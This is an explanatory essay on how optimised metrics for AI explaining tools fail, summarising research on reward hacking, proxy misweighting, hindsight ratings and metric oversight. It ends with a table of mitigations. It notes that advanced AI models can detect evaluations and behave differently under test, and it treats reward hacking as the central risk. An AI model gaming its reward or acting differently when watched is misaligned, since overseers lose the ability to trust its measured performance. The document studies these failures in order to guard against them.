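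Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since a hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), counts a proxy as hackable only if it correlates with the goal under the original behaviour and maximising it leaves the goal less well met than before. The metric that omits caveats meets the second part of this definition when caveats matter a lot, but not when they matter a fifth as much. This test is more useful for developers. Skalse and colleagues' theorem still rules out a general guarantee, and they conclude that protection must come from restricting what the system can do, limiting how hard it optimises, or giving up reward optimisation.

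### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave out relevant features. A proxy might instead include every relevant feature but weight them wrongly, or it might measure something that only correlates with the goal. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the first case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their "tradeoff proxies" increase with every feature people care about, but may trade one feature for another at the wrong rate.

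If the developers add caveats to the metric, at one point per word against two for evidence, the highest score still comes from 200 words of evidence and no caveats, so the addition doesn't help readers. But the harm from wrong weights is limited. Cross and colleagues show that optimising a tradeoff proxy leads to a state where no feature can rise without another falling. On this page those are the states that use all 200 words, and the worst of them is worth 14.1, or 71 per cent of the best. Including every feature in the metric therefore guarantees that the page will be full, but the weights must also be right to guarantee that it will be good.

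Cross and colleagues also ask how many errors a metric can contain before unlimited optimisation might lead to the worst outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations, valued from 0 to 1, and none is perfect. One error is enough, because the metric could score 999 correctly and give full marks to the worst. If 50 explanations deserve full marks, a metric needs at least 51 errors before every way of optimising it must end at the worst one. With a single error, the worst explanation only ties with the 50 perfect ones, and a random choice among the top scorers picks it about 2 per cent of the time. This favours metrics that give full marks more generously, though they distinguish less finely among good explanations.

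When outcomes vary continuously, no finite error rate is strict enough to exclude a disastrous metric, because a metric can have a very narrow spike of high scores at the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues stress that their proof shows such metrics exist but does not show that they are likely. The spike in the proof is artificial, and nothing suggests that ordinary readers' ratings have one.

### How much a fixed objective has to contain

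Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the difficulty in bits. They study objectives that score outcomes only, regardless of how a system reached them, and assume a system so capable that it finds the best policy for whatever objective it has. For such a system to stay above a chosen safety threshold v, the objective must contain at least

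(1/p) × D(v, ε)

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome, and ε is roughly the value that results from optimising an unrelated goal. D(v, ε) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities v and ε. The first factor is large because the objective has to rank many safe outcomes in case most are out of reach.

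With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a probability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only when safe outcomes are far rarer or harder to reach. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent for which describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions of such outcomes.

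The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this for groups of similar outcomes, but the paper argues informally that the requirement can remain enormous. Epistemic metrics score only outcomes, as the theorems require, but the other assumptions fit the explaining tool poorly. Similar explanations have similar value, the tool's developers can keep collecting ratings instead of fixing the objective in advance, and the tool can only write a page. The result is more relevant to agents with wide powers, including a fact-checker that could act on the sources it checks.

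The same paper also has a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the objective is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimised with some level of pressure, makes the system do better than it would with no information. This requires only that the policies one would otherwise choose among blindly sometimes differ in value. The theorem does not give the size of the gain or the point at which to stop optimising. On the 200-word page, a metric that counts only evidence raises understanding from 17.1 to 19.3 if the developers stop when the page is full, so even a crude metric can be worth using when optimisation is limited.

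### Measuring beyond the tool's reach

Causal failure happens when a change to the tool raises the score without advancing the goal. When the goal is understanding, a delayed, unassisted test on new questions prevents most of these failures. In the study of Turkish high-school students, an unaided exam revealed a loss that had not shown up in practice scores.

The average score can still rise without any gain in understanding if the mix of readers who take the test changes. Suppose half of the readers understood the page and would score 70 per cent, and the other half would score 30. If 60 per cent of each group return for the test a week later, the average is 50. If a redesign then makes the struggling readers less willing to return, and only 30 per cent of them do, the average rises to about 57 although nobody has learned more. Developers can reduce this error by paying people to return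 and by trying to reach every reader who saw the page, including those who gave up.

Randomised trials keep readers' prior knowledge and interest from biasing a comparison between pages, but they cannot make a bad measure valid. The experiment in which invented citations raised trust was randomised, and a developer who used trust as the metric would have taken it as proof that invented citations improve the product. Random assignment also doesn't protect against readers dropping out afterwards. A trial with a delayed, unassisted test and good follow-up removes causal failure for the understanding that the test covers, and no other design discussed here comes close to doing so.

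The same separation is possible for accuracy when the tool cannot affect the outcome. Forecasts of rain meet this condition, but forecasts about legislation do not always. For trust, developers can use a fixed set of questions with known answers to measure how often users accept right advice and, separately, how often they accept wrong advice. A more persuasive tone then counts against the tool when it leads users to accept wrong advice.

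### What only the user can report

Some states can be measured only by asking the person, such as whether a reader felt less lost or whether advice suited what they wanted. If the goal is relief, asking about it directly is appropriate, and a soothing page that provides relief has met that goal. Causal failure arises when the feeling is used as a proxy for something else, or when the goal is the judgement a person would reach on reflection but the rating records a first impression.

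Developers can ask for ratings later, away from the cues that distort them. They can wait until the reader has tried to explain the dispute. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, trying to explain something lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it. Developers can also wait until the reader has acted on the advice. Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried a faster version of this second approach by showing evaluators a simulation of the advice's possible consequences before they rated it. Across tasks such as shopping and choosing an online course, training on these hindsight ratings served users better than training on immediate ratings.

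Hindsight helps most when consequences are visible and affect the person giving the rating. Someone who buys the wrong earbuds will find out, but someone who forms a false belief about the minimum wage may never encounter a consequence. A simulated consequence is only as good as the model that produced it. People also see only what happened after they took the advice, not what would have happened otherwise. Asking later doesn't help if long use of a tool has changed the standard by which people judge it, though comparing them with people who have not used the tool might reveal the change.

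### Raising the cost of an attack

Better metric design can make an attack harder to attempt and less likely to succeed, but the attacker's reward depends on how the metric is used. In the earlier prediction-market example, a 10 per cent risk of a faked result raised the value of a one-dollar share from 5 cents to 14.5 cents. If the market instead settles by a majority of three sources, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of being faked, the chance of a false result falls to 2.8 per cent and the share is worth 7.7 cents. If all three sources copy the same map, the risk stays at 10 per cent and the share is still worth 14.5 cents.

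Settling the question late also helps, because an attacker has to keep up the deception until then, and more evidence may have come out in the meantime. The people who settle it should have no stake in the answer, which rules out the measured party, as Volkswagen's case shows. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and co-authors, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes how the company's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test and change the car's performance during the test. The essay adds that advanced AI models can now sometimes detect when someone is evaluating them, so the model itself may behave differently under test even if no one instructs it to.

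Low stakes are the best protection against adversarial failure, but nobody can design them into a metric. When a metric proves reliable, more people use it, and there is more to gain from corrupting it. Better design can therefore reduce adversarial failure, but the failure can be removed only where nobody able to interfere has anything to gain.

### Hidden questions and several metrics

Manheim's advice against gaming includes secrecy, randomisation, diversification, and choosing the metric after the event. Secrecy and randomisation suit quizzes. In the earlier example, tuning on a fixed quiz raised the score to 100 per cent, though the page still conveyed only ten of the 40 points worth knowing about the dispute. If each reader instead gets five questions drawn at random from all 40 points, a page that conveys any ten of them earns 25 per cent on average. The score can then rise only if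 readers learn more of the 40 points.

One reader's score varies by about 18 percentage points because of the random draw alone, so developers should draw separately for each reader, which cuts the error in the average score to under 2 points over 100 readers. The larger weakness is that the list of questions may be incomplete. If nobody wrote a question about what economists dispute, rotating the existing questions will never reveal the gap, and the tool can omit those disputes without penalty, as the 200-word page omitted its caveats.

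Keeping the test questions secret becomes less effective with repeated use, even if no question leaks, because developers who tune on the scores gradually fit the page to the hidden questions. Choosing the questions after the tool is finished avoids this for one evaluation, but those questions are no longer new in the next round of development. This approach also suits tools better than people, who may reasonably object to being judged by rules that nobody had announced.

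Diversification means using several metrics, and its effect depends on how developers combine them. The Issues in Science and Technology essay argues against a single overall score, because gains on one measure can hide losses on another. Its example is hiring systems that report separately on accuracy, equal selection rates between groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. On the 200-word page, a weighted sum let the tool cut every caveat. Requiring at least 50 words of caveats prevents this, and the tool then writes 150 words of evidence and reaches an understanding of 19.3, close to the best possible 20. Developers can set such a minimum without knowing the exact value of a caveat.

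The tool might then fill the 50 words with stock warnings, since the metric measures only length. Manheim and Garrabrant note that optimising several metrics works much like optimising one, and Neth points out that a set of proxies can all miss the same feature if nobody can measure it. More metrics help when they miss different things, but polishing the tool's output would probably raise self-rated understanding, satisfaction and trust together.

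### A metric kept in reserve, and when to stop

A held-out metric is one that developers measure but never optimise. It reveals all four failures but cannot prevent them, as the old test did when Koretz and his colleagues gave it to classes that had since prepared for another. It stays useful only if developers don't base decisions on it too often. A team that writes ten versions and ships the one with the best held-out score has selected on that metric and needs another one to check the winner. The held-out metric also has to be a different kind of measure from the one in use, because a second quiz can reveal gains limited to the first quiz's questions but not a weakness that all quizzes share.

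Developers can use a reserve metric to decide when to stop optimizing. Neth calls a simple version of this "chill optimization": optimize the best available proxy, stop when the goal starts to fall, build a better proxy and repeat. Developers only need to know whether the goal is rising or falling. The procedure limits the damage, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement, since the goal may fall from the first step.

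The direction is hard to determine. Developers would need to test about 400 readers for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual level of significance, and a delayed test would give the result a week after the change. They could instead stop optimising the proxy by a rule that does not require detecting the fall, such as Karwowski and colleagues', but this gives up some of the reward and requires a bound on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal.

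Developers can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under their original condition, that a proxy leads to the best state if it always covers the features where resources do the most and the least good, and everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, in which case nobody would need a proxy. The practical substitute is to collect fresh ratings, but the benefits levelled off in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

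### Watching the instruments

All of these designs can lose their value over time. The Issues in Science and Technology essay argues that replacing each worn-out benchmark with a harder or more secret one is necessary but insufficient, because developers will optimise against the replacement too. Gasser and co-authors want oversight bodies to check routinely whether a metric still measures what it was meant to. Each major evaluation would have an expiry date, after which it would count only if someone had validated it again. Evaluators with different incentives would also check one another.

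The essay lists several warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the ceiling, shrinking differences between the best systems, gains on a benchmark without gains in real use, and test material in the training data. The first two are ambiguous, because scores would also bunch near the top if ten explanation tools all became excellent. A gap between test scores and real results is much stronger evidence, but finding it requires a measure of real results. The essay cites a March 2026 report by NIST, the US standards institute, that found monitoring after release still underdeveloped.

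The essay offers an argument and some precedents, such as American rules under which makers of AI-based medical devices plan in advance how they will validate later changes. It does not report a trial in which such oversight caught a decaying metric sooner. Its claim that all metrics decay under enough pressure is too broad. Weather forecasters who want better Brier scores cannot change the rainfall, so honest measurements of rain remain a sound check however hard forecasters compete. Decay threatens metrics that depend on a limited stock of questions, on people's impressions or on a source that someone can influence. Most measures of understanding and trust depend on one of these, so expiry dates make sense for them. The essay acknowledges that the reviewers' own checks can decay too. Those checks need to be tied to evidence that the tool cannot influence, such as a delayed test or a settled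 outcome.

### Verdicts by variant and metric

In the table, "removable" means that a feasible design eliminates the failure under the stated condition, and "reducible" means that some of it remains under any feasible design.

| Variant | Understanding | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Some shortfall is unavoidable, but reducible with more questions and readers; a fresh test corrects the overestimate | Some shortfall is unavoidable, but reducible with many cases of both right and wrong advice | Removable if the scored questions are the only ones that matter and the key is correct; otherwise reducible |
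| Extremal | Reducible, if developers test unusual drafts, set minimums for what the metric omits and limit optimisation | Reducible, if developers recheck reliance on right and wrong advice as the tool changes | Removable if developers check every answer that matters against the truth; reducible with raters or a sample |
| Causal | Removable for tested understanding, with random assignment, full follow-up and a delayed, unassisted test on new questions; only reducible for self-ratings | Removable for reliance on a fixed set of questions with known answers; only reducible for reported trust and for advice that depends on the user's values | Removable if the tool cannot influence the outcome or its measurement; reducible if forecasts change events |
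| Adversarial | Reducible, with supervised tests and pay that does not depend on scores | Reducible, if someone other than the developer does the measuring | Reducible, with late resolution by several independent sources; removable only if nobody able to interfere stands to gain |
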